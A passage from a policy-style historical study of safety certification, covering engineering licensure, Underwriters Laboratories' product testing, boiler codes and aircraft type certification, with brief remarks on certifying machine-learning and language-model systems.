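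Federal employees are also generally exempt, because courts have held that state license laws do not bind the federal government. Some agencies choose to require licenses anyway (Golden 2017, *NSPE Makes Progress in Campaign Against Exemptions*). The Army Corps of Engineers does so for its senior engineering posts. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil well blowout, the Interior Department spent six years writing safety rules, which require a licensed engineer to review and certify certain changes to a well's casing and cement.

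NSPE wants to abolish the exemptions. Its *Licensure Exemptions* argues that someone in the chain of decisions should have a duty to safety that overrides every other consideration, and that only licensed engineers have an enforceable duty of this kind. A licensed engineer who refuses to approve a dangerous design can point to the risk of losing the license. A contributor to *Machine Design* argued that licensed engineers in charge at Boeing could well have prevented the 737 MAX 8 crashes. That is possible, but licensed engineers also approve dangerous designs, as in the Hyatt Regency case.

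The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME, 2014), by contrast, defended the exemption in a position statement, arguing that ending it would impose costs on engineers and companies without benefiting the public. Part of its objection was that states have different continuing education rules, which makes it hard to keep licenses in several states. ASME offered to reconsider if most licensing boards adopted similar requirements.

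Another reason to treat manufacturing differently, unrelated to cost, is that mass-produced goods can be tested by sample. A hair dryer comes off a production line in thousands of identical copies, so a laboratory can test a few to destruction before approving the rest. A bridge or a hotel walkway is usually built once, so the public has to rely on the designer. A license for the designer adds less when someone actually tests the product. This argument is weakest for products that are too complex to test thoroughly and for those that no outsider tests.

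### The examination that software engineers did not take

Software has both of those weaknesses, and some engineers tried to extend licensing to it. Texas recognized software engineering as a licensed discipline in 1998, although no examination in the subject existed.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest American society of computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers in 1999. It argued that the field had no agreed body of knowledge that would reliably enable someone who mastered it to produce safe software, so a license would give the public false assurance. The ACM also consulted a task force led by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, whose experiment had shown that separately written programs tend to fail together. The task force advised that licensing would not be effective in making safety-critical software safer. One difficulty was that candidates would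 have to pass the general examination in engineering fundamentals, much of which covers physical subjects that programmers never use.

Supporters of licensing, including many in the IEEE Computer Society, replied that the public already depended on software in medical devices and power plants, and that it could not wait for perfect knowledge. Other branches of engineering had licensed people while their methods were still developing. They said a license would set a minimum standard for people who offered their services to the public on systems that could endanger life, and most programmers would never need one. Volunteers had begun to write down what a competent software engineer should know, and the IEEE Computer Society published a full guide in 2004.

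The history of engineering partly supports the case for licensing. Wyoming's board examined its first candidates decades before anyone accredited engineering courses, and the early papers were poor. But the Wyoming examiners could at least tell a good map from a bad one, whereas the ACM doubted that examiners could identify which programmers would write safe code. The example of older professions doesn't resolve that doubt.

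NCEES began offering a professional examination in software engineering in 2013. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings, and in 2018 NCEES announced that it would drop the examination after April 2019.

Most software engineers work for companies that do not need them to be licensed, and few have a licensed engineer above them to supervise the required four years of experience. This explains the low numbers more simply than concluding that the ACM was right. Only about 9 percent of electrical engineers are licensed, even though their curriculum has been settled for generations. Without a legal requirement, even a good software examination would probably have attracted few candidates. The episode shows that a credential can fail when going without it has no consequences, but it does not resolve the dispute about knowledge.

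### Which conditions existed in 1907

Licensing began with some of the seven conditions in place and others missing.

| Condition | Wyoming in 1907 | Later development |
|---|---|---|
| Loss record | Partial: the state's office saw faulty maps, but Johnston's letter gives no count of them | Inquiries into single disasters and complaints to boards |
| Written standard | Partial: a law and a scored examination, set by one state | ASCE's model law in 1910 and the council's Model Law in 1932 |
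| Repeatable test | No evidence that another board would have reached the same result | Shared examinations from 1965, in use by every board by 1984 |
| Stable object | Weak: a person's skills can fade after the examination | Continuing education in many states |
| Competent assessors | Partial: a board of examiners, but no accredited courses behind it | Accreditation of engineering courses from the 1930s |
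| Independence with access | Partial: a state board gave the verdict, but it examined candidates and not their later work | Powers to investigate complaints |
| Consequences | Present: a person without a license could not legally offer services as an engineer | Revocation, as in Missouri in 1986 |

The body that accredits engineering courses, now called ABET, was incorporated in 1934, according to UEC Journal (2015). More than half of the states already had license laws by then. Independence was less of a problem for licensing boards than it is for a certifier that depends on its clients' fees. In Indiana, engineers had paid about $58,000 into the state's general fund by the early 1930s, and Calef complained that the board could not spend the surplus. A board in that position gains nothing by passing a weak candidate, though its members often work in the same trade and may benefit from keeping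 good candidates out. Colorado's first board, for example, included representatives of the four national engineering societies.

Consequences were the strongest of the seven from the start, because Johnston's office could already refuse a water permit, which gave applicants an immediate reason to hire someone with a license. The repeatable test came much later, in 1965, when 30 states first gave the same examination. By then every state had been licensing engineers for at least 18 years. Before the shared examination, a candidate whom one board judged competent might well have failed in a neighboring state.

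## Historical record: product testing and Underwriters Laboratories

Fire insurers began testing electrical products in Chicago thirteen years before Wyoming licensed its first engineer. Unlike a licensing board, they had a financial motive, because they paid for the damage when a product started a fire.

### From the Chicago fair to a laboratory

In 1892, insurers considered refusing to cover the World's Columbian Exposition, a fair due to open in Chicago the following year. Its builders were running miles of electrical wiring close to walls of plaster and jute, a flammable fiber. Two insurers' associations brought in William Merrill, an electrical engineer who inspected wiring for insurers in Boston. *Engineering Progress* (2016), Underwriters Laboratories' authorized history, reports that his inspections helped persuade insurers to cover the fair. The fair had no major electrical fire,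 according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, although smaller ones broke out. The record of one fair is not enough to determine how many fires the inspections prevented.

Merrill's employers in Boston had turned down his proposal for a testing laboratory, but the Chicago insurers agreed to pay for one. He set it up on the third floor of a fire insurance patrol station with $350 of equipment, one helper and a clerk. His first report, dated March 24, 1894, concerned an asbestos paper that was supposed to be fireproof and nonabsorbent. Merrill found that it did not burn but soaked up water, which made it unsuitable as electrical insulation. In 1895, he and his staff completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 per test.

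Merrill was right that asbestos resists fire. UL acknowledges that its later work helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools, before people learned that inhaling the fibers could kill. The early tests dealt with fire, so a product could pass them and still pose a danger that nobody was testing for.

### Why insurers wanted tests

*A Symbol of Safety* (Brearley, 1923) is friendly to UL, which held the copyright, but it says the insurers set up the laboratory out of "pure self-interest". They needed to know how likely a particular kind of switch or wire was to start a fire so that they could set premiums high enough to pay claims without overcharging customers.

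Insurers learned from claims which new products were causing trouble. After an engineer discovered a cheap way to make acetylene gas in 1892, people began lighting buildings with it, and the crude generators that produced it tended to explode. Insurers in Chicago assigned an engineer, William Robinson, to study them. Others in Boston and Atlanta did similar work, and their reports conflicted. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, responded by concentrating the testing in Chicago.

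If an unsafe product wrongly passed a test, an insurer that relied on the result would soon pay for it in claims, whereas the paid certifier in Strausz's model loses only future fees. But insurers can also profit from a dangerous product if they charge enough to cover the claims, so their interest was in measuring hazards accurately, not necessarily in eliminating them.

### Wiring rules, then product standards

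The first written rules for electrical wiring predated Underwriters Laboratories. New York's fire insurers had printed a short circular that left much to their inspectors' judgment. In 1891, insurers and electrical companies issued a set of national rules, and insurance inspectors met twice the next year to revise them. Rival sets of rules remained in use until 1897, when insurers, engineers, architects and the electrical industry agreed on the first National Electrical Code.

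These rules mainly covered how electricians should install equipment. An inspector could see whether a wire had been run correctly, but not whether its rubber insulation was sound or whether a fuse would work. The laboratory could test both. In 1898, it published its first list of approved fittings and devices, according to Wernick's company history, *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*.

UL published its first product standard in 1903, nine years after the first test. It covered tin-clad fire doors, which have a wooden core inside a metal skin. Until then, the engineers had to rely on the wiring rules, their own judgment and the maker's claims. They could show that a claim was false, as Merrill did with the asbestos paper, but they had no published standard of their own that a maker could check in advance to see what would pass.

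Manufacturers helped write the standards. Merrill asked them how they tested their own goods and what minimum requirements they thought fair. This gave the laboratory knowledge it lacked, though it also gave makers a chance to keep the requirements low. By 1922, the standards for wiring devices filled more than 500 pages. A light switch, for example, had to survive being turned on and off 6,000 times, equivalent to one use every evening for about sixteen years.

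The engineers also tested for misuse. When a maker submitted an electric hand dryer for washrooms, the engineers tied down its foot switch to see whether it would ignite anything nearby if someone left a bucket on the pedal. They tested a toaster meant to sell for ten cents by placing it on a pine board with a square of asbestos in place of the bread, and it was in flames within six minutes.

### Labels and visits to the factory

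A sample that passes such tests shows little about the units made later. *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012) reprints an address that Merrill gave to the National Fire Protection Association in May 1914, in which he said that "a laboratory test of a sample ware is, of itself, insufficient." He thought relying on such a test was unfair to makers as well as users, presumably because an honest maker would have to compete with rivals who made their goods more cheaply after the test.

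UL responded by inspecting factories and labeling the goods that matched the approved sample. Merrill dated this service to 1905, while Brearley and UL's own history give 1906. By 1914, inspectors were visiting about 1,000 factories, and 60 percent of the work took place outside the laboratories. Makers used about 40 million labels in 1913 and more than 500 million a year by 1922.

In the system Brearley describes, an engineer checked before production began that the factory could make the device. The local inspector then worked from a handbook written for that product, and the maker received a copy. Some visits were unannounced. The maker could not change the design, even to improve it, or move production to another factory without consulting UL. Inspectors also bought labeled wire from shops and took samples of it from buildings.

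One manufacturer with twelve plants under UL inspection thought the visits were unnecessary because his own requirements were stricter than UL's. Inspectors from UL found that some plants were ignoring his instructions and that none of his own inspectors was rejecting defective goods, problems that took three years to correct.

In industries with many manufacturers, UL used a demerit system. If 5 percent of a company's roofing samples failed one of the factory tests, the company received 30 demerits. If 7 percent failed, it received 48, because a failure rate above 6 percent brought an extra penalty. When a company had too many demerits, UL notified it, usually by telegraph, that it could no longer use UL's label. UL then investigated the factory and restored the label once the company had fixed the problem.

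### Who paid and who decided

Insurers paid for the early laboratory, and in 1903 the National Board gave money to expand it and build a fireproof headquarters. Merrill later put the insurers' total contribution at about a quarter of a million dollars. Manufacturers' fees gradually replaced the insurers' funding. UL says it separated its finances from the National Board in 1917, while Wernick dates the separation about a year earlier.

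The National Board and UL had different reasons for separating. C. F. Shallcross of the National Board wanted to keep the Board out of lawsuits over UL's work, including one about fire hoses and another about acetylene equipment. Merrill wanted outsiders to see that UL was independent of the insurers, and he complained about press notices that exaggerated how much the insurers gave. In the letters that Underwriters Laboratories quotes, neither man worried that fees might make UL depend on manufacturers.

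UL had some protection against that. Makers paid for testing whether or not their products passed, and in 1916 about half passed. UL charged what each test cost plus a share of its overheads. Labels cost from half a cent for a length of electrical cord to $7.50 for a large fire extinguisher, and rarely came to more than 1 percent of a product's price. But a product that passed brought in label fees for as long as it sold, so UL still earned more from a pass than from a refusal.

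Merrill's 1914 address stressed that UL's engineers did not have the final word, but it did not discuss the fees. A council of 22 outside experts, including the director of the federal Bureau of Standards, had to approve every report before UL released it. By 1923 there were five specialized councils, and their rules excluded any official with a personal interest in the decisions. Insurers kept a good deal of influence even without paying. A manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company chaired UL's board from 1921 to 1938.

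Brearley tells of a manufacturer who gave a thousand-dollar watch to each of the four engineers who had suggested improvements to his device. They handed the watches to UL's president, who made the manufacturer take them back. UL's refusal to list electric irons for years is more persuasive evidence of its independence, because each rejection cost it a potential source of label fees. Irons became popular after 1912 but often started fires, and according to Wernick, UL did not list one until 1926, when a model with automatic temperature control passed.

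The irons were still on sale. When UL refused a product, it sent the maker a detailed report and told nobody else, so a shopper who didn't find an iron on UL's list could not tell whether it had failed or had never been tested.

### How a voluntary label became hard to avoid

UL had no legal power to keep a product off the market. Its influence came through cities and insurers. According to Brearley, electrical contractors preferred labeled goods because inspectors from both would look for the label. An owner with unlabeled wiring might have trouble passing inspection or getting insurance at the best rate.

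A 1922 auction in Brooklyn gives a rough idea of what UL's listing was worth. The auctioneer told dealers that a case of electrical receptacles was approved, and it sold for $10 per hundred. When the buyer found that UL had not listed them, the auctioneer had to offer the case again, and the highest bid was $4.

In 1923, local rules still varied between states, and even between townships in the same state. Cities are still adding products to their rules. In March 2023, New York's city council voted to require certification to UL standards for all electric bicycles and other powered mobility devices sold or rented in the city (Brady 2023, *129 Years*). In such cases the government makes certification mandatory and the private laboratory does the testing, which is why UL objects when companies describe a product as "UL approved".

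### Certification today

The modern procedure closely resembles the one Brearley described. For a household toaster, it goes roughly as follows.

1. The maker identifies the right standard, in this case UL 1026, which covers household electric cooking appliances. Some of the toaster's parts may already have UL's separate mark for components, which reduces the testing needed.
2. The maker sends samples to a laboratory, with drawings and a list of parts and materials.
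3. Engineers examine how the toaster is built and test it in normal use and under foreseeable faults, such as bread that jams and catches fire.
4. The laboratory reports the results. If the toaster fails, the maker can change the design and try again.
5. If it passes, the laboratory authorizes the maker to use its mark and writes a description of the certified design.
6. Inspectors visit the factory unannounced, often about four times a year, and compare the toasters on the production line with that description.
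7. If the toasters differ, the maker must correct them or remove the mark. The laboratory can withdraw its authorization if the problem continues.

In the mid-2000s, the testing usually took about six months and often cost several thousand dollars, according to an encyclopedia entry published alongside Wernick's history.

Federal workplace safety rules used to accept product approvals only from UL and Factory Mutual. MET Laboratories of Baltimore, a smaller competitor, challenged this arrangement. OSHA's 1988 program opened product approval to any laboratory that met its requirements, and MET was the first laboratory it recognized.

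Competition among certifiers lets manufacturers look for a lenient one. But the program also placed UL under a supervisor, 94 years after Merrill's first report.

UL remained a nonprofit until 2012, when it moved testing and certification into a commercial subsidiary. Since 2022 it has been three organizations: UL Research Institutes; UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes the standards; and UL Solutions, which sells testing and certification. UL Solutions listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024, at a value of about $7 billion. UL Standards & Engagement sold those shares but kept control of the company. The body that publishes the standards therefore has a large financial stake in a business that tests products against them. Panels that include manufacturers, regulators and consumer groups vote on the standards, which limits how far the owner could favor its own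 company.

### Steam boilers

Insurers had inspected steam boilers for almost three decades before Merrill opened his laboratory. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold insurance and regular inspections together and could refuse to cover a boiler that its engineers thought unsafe. Its magazine, *The Locomotive*, published lists of boiler explosions. The federal government had required inspections of steamboat boilers since 1838, but most boilers on land had no such protection.

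On March 20, 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. Investigators blamed a crack in a seam where two metal plates overlapped. The overlap hid such cracks from inspectors, so the best remedy was to change how manufacturers built boilers. Massachusetts created a board to write construction rules in 1907, and Ohio later adopted its own. Boiler makers now faced the prospect of different rules in every state. ASME, the mechanical engineers' society, appointed a committee in 1911 to write a uniform code and completed the first edition in 1914. As states adopted the code, state and insurance company inspectors checked boilers during construction.

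For both boilers and electrical products, insurers paid for inspections before a national standard existed, and manufacturers later had a commercial reason to want uniform rules. But the boiler code came 48 years after Hartford's first policies, while the National Electrical Code came three years after Merrill's first test. A disaster and state laws pushed the boiler code forward, whereas insurers and the electrical industry agreed on wiring rules without waiting for either.

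Hartford and UL also inspected for different purposes. Boilers wear out under pressure, so Hartford's engineers inspected each one repeatedly. UL could not revisit every light switch in the country, so it focused its inspections on the factories that made them.

### When electrical products met the seven conditions

| Condition | When it was met | What insurers contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss record | Partly before 1891, as insurers linked fires to wiring | Claims and fire reports |
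| Written standard | 1891 for wiring, with a unified code in 1897; from 1903 for UL's own product standards | Drafting, shared with the industry |
| Repeatable test | By 1914, according to Merrill | Money for the laboratory and its equipment |
| Stable object | 1905 or 1906, with factory inspections | Backing for the service, which makers paid for |
| Competent assessors | A handful in 1894; a degree course from 1903 | Early salaries, the course and scholarships |
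| Independence with access | Independent of makers from 1894, but reliant on their fees from about 1917 | Early funding, which made fees less important |
| Consequences | From the 1890s for products; from 1988 for laboratories | Higher premiums or refusal of cover |

The date for a repeatable test is the least certain. Merrill said in 1914 that the Chicago and New York laboratories got identical results, but he gave no figures. The degree course is better documented. Insurers arranged for the Armour Institute in Chicago to teach fire protection engineering, and an insurers' bureau paid for 25 new four-year scholarships every year.

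Insurers contributed something to every condition, but they could not have written good product standards without the manufacturers' knowledge, and they never created a formal way to discipline a bad laboratory. Fires were also frequent, about 1,500 a day in the United States by the early 1920s, so insurers could learn fairly quickly which products were causing them. Companies insuring against rare AI disasters would not have that advantage.

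## Historical record: type certification of aircraft

UL also tried to certify aircraft, with little success. Insurers turned to it in 1920 because they could not estimate the risks of flying. According to UL's *Safety Takes Flight*, members of the insurers' association agreed that from July 1921 they would cover a plane only if UL had registered it. UL then also offered an airworthiness certificate. One of its engineers inspected the plane, filled in a 17-page form and, for his own safety, watched a test flight from the ground. UL certified only 11 planes between 1922 and 1925.

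UL had less influence over pilots than over electrical contractors. According to Watner's *Chaos in the Air*, a pilot could buy an Army surplus trainer for about $300, and in most places no law required a license for the plane or the pilot. The insurers' association disbanded in 1926 after heavy losses.

### Why aviation companies asked for regulation

Companies that wanted to sell air travel had to persuade people that it was safe. The Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, a trade body, counted about 1,200 civilian planes in 1922. Established companies operated half of them and had 12 accidents, which injured seven people. Itinerant pilots, who toured the country selling short rides, had 122 accidents, which injured 100 people, according to TIME's *Dangerous Gypsies*. The chamber blamed poor equipment, lack of inspection, poor piloting and stunts.

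The trade body had an interest in making its members' competitors look dangerous, and the figures don't show how many hours each group flew. But the government's air mail service, which inspected its planes after every trip, also had a good record, with one fatal accident in a year of about 2.5 million miles, according to *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925*. Careful operators could evidently fly much more safely than the public expected, but passengers had no easy way to identify them. This was Akerlof's problem of hidden quality, and the better companies wanted the government to solve it.

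Large investments made federal regulation of aviation urgent. A 1925 law let private companies carry air mail under contract, which attracted large investors to an industry that still had no liability insurance, according to Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Lee (1984), in *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926*, considers this an exaggeration because Hoover knew of other such industries, but agrees that aviation's supporters wanted federal rules.

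### The 1926 Act and the first certificate

President Calvin Coolidge signed the U.S. *Air Commerce Act of 1926* on May 20 of that year. It required the Secretary of Commerce to rate aircraft for airworthiness, examine pilots and mechanics, set traffic rules, and investigate accidents and publish their causes. The Secretary could demand a new plane's design calculations before registering it. He could also suspend or revoke certificates, though the holder had a right to a public hearing.

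William MacCracken, a lawyer and former Army pilot who had helped draft the Act, ran the new Aeronautics Branch. He wrote its first regulations after many conferences with pilots, manufacturers, the armed forces and the Post Office. The regulations took effect on December 31, 1926. According to *The first regulations* (Parks, 2011), seven of their 45 pages dealt with airworthiness.

Any plane that carried people or goods between states for pay now needed a federal license. A type certificate was optional, but it suited a manufacturer that built many identical planes, because without one, inspectors would have to analyze and test each plane as if it were a new design. The applicant submitted drawings, descriptions of the engine and structure, and a stress analysis signed by the responsible engineer, all under oath.

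The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Air Commerce Regulations* (1927) set numerical requirements for strength and endurance. In a steep pull-up, the wings of the lightest planes had to bear 6.5 times the load of level flight, and those of the heaviest 4 times. A new type of engine had to run for 50 hours on a test bench. The landing gear of a fully loaded plane had to survive a drop of 18 to 24 inches, depending on the plane's weight.

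Some requirements allowed a calculation in place of a test. Engineers divided a plane's weight in pounds by its horsepower and, separately, by its wing area in square feet. If the two results multiplied to 200 or less and added up to 30 or less, the plane could skip the tests of takeoff, climb and landing distance. A 3,000-pound plane with 200 horsepower and 300 square feet of wing, for example, qualified because its results, 15 and 10, multiply to 150 and add up to 25.

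If the design was satisfactory, an inspector compared a finished plane with the drawings, and then the plane had to pass flight tests. One was a half-hour flight with a full load to check stability. In another, the pilot flew five figure eights around two markers at 800 feet, without gaining or losing more than 200 feet.

The Buhl company applied for a type certificate for its Airster, an open three-seat biplane, on January 31, 1927. It received Aircraft Type Certificate No. 1 57 days later, on March 29. John Hosch, who had graduated in engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology two years earlier, signed the certificate for the government. He died the following month after an airplane accident on duty, according to *The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate*.

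A manufacturer with a certificate had to get approval for any change to the design. Every three months, it also had to swear that every plane it was building under the certificate matched the approved design. Federal inspectors could examine a licensed plane at any time and place.

The Branch was short of money and staff, but it had issued 9 type certificates by the end of June 1927, 47 by mid-1928, 170 by mid-1929 and 287 by January 15, 1930, according to the FAA's *The First Federal Aviation Regulator*. To speed up the work, it published a handbook in October 1927 with detailed engineering standards that every design had to meet. It had already certified at least nine designs by then.

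MacCracken told manufacturers that his engineers would check their plans, but "mainly we'll rely on you to comply voluntarily", as Watner quotes him. He was also lenient with violators. According to a history of its legal office by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which now does the Branch's work, 54 percent of violators in the year to June 1928 received no penalty, and the usual fine was $25, although the law set it at $500.

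### Strong enough when new

The 1927 regulations required wings, control surfaces and landing gear to meet their strength limits "as when new". They contained no test for metal fatigue, in which small loads repeated many times start a crack and make it grow until the part breaks. A wing could carry 6.5 times its normal load at inspection and still break years later in ordinary flight.

Engineers had known about fatigue for generations. A German mining official, Wilhelm Albert, published tests on conveyor chains in 1837. Between 1858 and 1870, August Wöhler measured the loads on railway axles and showed that repeated stresses could break metal even when each was well below the level that would break it in one application. Schütz (1996) notes in *A History of Fatigue* that a British laboratory had tested a large aircraft component for fatigue by about 1925. But the field lacked a way to predict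 how many flights a particular structure would survive. That required records of the loads that planes met in service, and few existed.

Accidents sped up progress. Schütz traces German research in the 1930s to a fatal fatigue failure in a wing strut of a Dornier Merkur airliner. This was probably the crash of September 23, 1927. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the Merkur lost its left wing on a flight from Berlin to Munich, and all seven people aboard died. In 1954, two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air after repeated pressurization had fatigued their fuselages. Britain withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness, according to This Day in Aviation.

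The 1927 regulations left out a known hazard, as the hair dryer standard did before 1987. Aviation regulators had a harder problem because nobody in 1927 knew how to write a good fatigue test for a wing, whereas UL's engineers could test a dryer by dropping it into water.

### How regulators certify an airliner today

A new airliner typically takes five to nine years to certify. The manufacturer applies to the FAA, or in Europe to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and the two sides agree on the certification basis, the list of rules the design must meet. These are normally the rules in force when the manufacturer applies. If the plane has a novel feature that the rules don't cover, the regulator writes special conditions for it. A manufacturer that modifies an existing model can instead apply to amend the old certificate, and parts that haven't changed can often stay under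 older rules.

The manufacturer and the regulator then agree on a means of compliance for each rule, which may be a calculation, a laboratory test, an inspection, a flight test or some combination. They agree on it before testing because many rules require a result without specifying how to prove it, and a manufacturer that chose the method after running its tests could pick whichever one its design passed.

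Years of analysis and testing follow. The structure must hold for at least three seconds under one and a half times the highest load expected in service. Engineers put a complete airframe through many thousands of simulated flights to look for fatigue, and they must show that inspectors will find a growing crack before it becomes dangerous. The manufacturer must show that a full load of passengers can leave within 90 seconds using only half the exits. Before each test, someone must confirm that the item being tested matches the drawings, because a result from a different item would not be evidence about the design.

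The company's pilots fly the plane first. When the regulator is satisfied with the results, its own pilots also fly the plane to check its handling, performance and behavior after failures. American rules also require at least 150 hours of flying to show that the plane and its equipment work reliably, or 300 hours if it has a new type of turbine engine. The regulator then issues the type certificate, with a data sheet that lists the plane's approved engines, weights and operating limits.

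A separate production certificate allows the factory to build the design. To get it, the manufacturer must show that its quality system will produce planes that match the design. Each finished plane then needs its own airworthiness certificate before it can carry passengers.

The regulator's work continues after the plane enters service. Manufacturers must report certain dangerous failures within 24 hours of identifying them. If the same fault could exist in other planes of that type, the regulator issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or modify them. The regulator can ground the planes until owners comply. These orders address faults that testing missed, which can appear in service because a fleet flies far more hours in its first few years than any test program could.

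### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

An airliner has thousands of parts that will sometimes fail. Section 1309, the system safety rule in both the American and European standards for large airplanes, makes the allowed frequency of a failure depend on its consequences. The rule uses phrases such as "extremely improbable", and official guidance attaches numbers to them.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
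|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the plane | About 1 in 1 billion |

Regulators derived the limit of one in a billion per flight hour from accident records. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one system-related accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally among them, so each could occur at most once per billion hours. The 100 was a convenient round number, so the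 target is a reasonable convention, not a measured boundary between safe and unsafe.

Because of the 3/n bound, nobody can confirm such a rate by flying, so engineers calculate it from component failure rates, which they can measure. Suppose a flight control computer fails once in 100,000 hours. If 1,000 of them each run 3,000 hours a year, about 30 will fail annually, enough for a fair estimate.

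One such computer is far too unreliable for a function whose loss would be catastrophic, so the designer installs two, either of which can do the job alone. On a five-hour flight, each has a 5 in 100,000 chance of failing. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

(5 × 10⁻⁵)² = 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight,

or 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. That is half the permitted rate, provided that both computers work at takeoff.

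Now suppose that 1 percent of the failures disable both computers at once, because of a water leak above the shelf they share, for example, or an error in software they both run. These joint failures alone occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 100 times the rate the target allows, even though each computer is as reliable as before.

The target can be met only if no more than about one failure in 20,000 has a shared cause. At 30 failures a year, observing 20,000 would take more than 600 years. The component data used in the calculation therefore cannot confirm its assumption that shared causes are this rare.

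Hidden failures have a similar effect. If the second computer can fail without warning and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours, it will be out of action an average of 0.5 percent of the time. The rate of losing both computers then rises to about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 50 times the target.

Engineers therefore search directly for shared causes of failure. They trace wires and pipes through each zone of the plane, consider what a burst tire or a broken engine blade could hit, and may use different hardware or separately written software in each channel. Under another part of the rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

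These calculations include no failure rate for software because regulators accept documented good practice instead, as Littlewood and Strigini describe. Developers follow a process that is stricter when an error would have more severe consequences, and at the strictest level they must trace every requirement through to the code and tests. The failure rate calculated for the whole system is only as reliable as the judgment that the software contains no serious error.

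### Delegation

Regulators have never had enough engineers to check everything themselves. The 1926 Act let the Secretary of Commerce accept reports from qualified people employed by manufacturers. The first people to act for the Branch in this way were 57 private physicians, whom it named in February 1927 to examine pilots, according to the FAA. A later manual from the Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), one of the agencies between the Branch and the FAA, mentions manufacturers using a "delegation option system".

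Under the current American system, which dates from 2005, the FAA can authorize a whole organization to make findings on its behalf. A large manufacturer sets up a unit of its own engineers and inspectors to do this work. The FAA approves the unit's procedures, audits its work, and decides which findings to reserve for FAA staff. The FAA also keeps the power to write special conditions and grant exemptions. The unit's engineers approve much of the routine data, such as a stress report on a familiar kind of bracket.

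Delegating certification work to a manufacturer's own engineers solves the problem of access better than any other arrangement, because an engineer who has worked on a wing for years knows where its weaknesses are. But that engineer is less independent, because their salary and promotion depend on a company that loses money when a finding delays a delivery. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 that gave the FAA more say over who serves in the company units that do this work and set penalties for managers who interfere with them.

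The FAA can supervise delegated work only if its own staff can recognize a bad finding. If the government cannot recruit people who understand a new technology, delegation may leave it approving reports it cannot question.

### Machine-learning components

Conventional aviation software is hard to certify, but it can be done because an assessor can ask which requirement each piece of code fulfills. An assessor can't do this with a neural network, whose behavior comes from millions of numbers adjusted during training, none of which corresponds to a requirement on its own.

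EASA published guidance on the problem in 2024. It sorts applications by how much authority the system has. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system works in a team with a person, and a Level 3 system acts with a high degree of autonomy. The guidance covers Levels 1 and 2. The developer must define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the training data represents them, test the model on separate data and monitor it in service. For a camera that helps pilots find a runway, the conditions would include the types of runway, the weather, the position of the sun and the angle of approach.

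The guidance allows models that finish learning before approval and excludes those that continue to learn in service. The network on the plane therefore has the same weights as the one the assessors examined.

In November 2025, EASA issued its first formal rule proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. It turns much of the guidance into draft specifications with accepted methods of meeting them, again for Levels 1 and 2. It covers supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labeled with correct answers, and unsupervised learning, in which the model finds patterns in unlabeled data. EASA took comments until February 2026 and planned a second proposal to apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

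The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes during use. It proposes starting with low-risk uses and extending existing methods as experience accumulates. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because that can obscure who is responsible for it.

Engineers from industry and the regulators have worked since 2019 on a joint standard for developing aviation systems that use machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its drafts start with the narrowest case, models that learn from labeled examples and are frozen before installation.

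A general-purpose language model would fit these methods poorly even if its developer stopped updating it. A runway detector has one task and a range of inputs that can be described, so assessors can check whether the test images cover that range. A language model accepts any text, and nobody can list all the conditions in which people will use it. Aviation regulators have made progress by admitting only systems whose test coverage can be checked.

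### When aircraft met the seven conditions

| Condition | When aircraft met it | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Loss record | Partly by 1922, in trade figures; from 1926, a federal duty to investigate accidents and publish causes | Power to compel testimony, added in 1934 |
| Written standard | December 31, 1926, with a detailed handbook in October 1927 | Any requirement on metal fatigue |
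| Repeatable test | Partly in 1927, through numerical limits on strength and flight | Evidence that different inspectors reached the same verdict |
| Stable object | 1927, with approval of changes and quarterly sworn statements | Regular federal checks of production |
| Competent assessors | A handful in 1927 | Enough staff, which encouraged delegation |
| Independence with access | 1926, for federal inspectors | Independent accident investigators |
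| Consequences | 1927, when commercial planes needed a license to fly between states | Firm enforcement, at least until 1928 |

U.S. Congress (1934) added the power to compel testimony and provided for statements of an accident's probable cause. The agency was still investigating accidents that its own decisions might have contributed to. According to Downs, this conflict of interest eventually led to an independent investigating body.

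Aircraft certification at least partly met all seven conditions within about two years of the Act, whereas engineering boards took almost six decades to adopt a shared examination. Aviation could move faster because one federal law covered the whole country and the leading companies wanted it to work. But a law can create inspectors, penalties and paperwork much faster than engineers can learn how structures fail. The government had certified 287 aircraft types by January 1930, when the German research that followed the Merkur failure had barely begun.

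## Trials and statistics: whether audits and licenses improve safety

Flying became much safer after 1927, but engines, navigation and weather forecasts improved too, so history alone can't show how much certification contributed. Researchers can estimate the effect of an audit or a license when it applies to some factories, workplaces or states but not to similar ones. They have done this for pollution audits, workplace inspections and midwives' licenses.

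### Factories that chose their own auditors

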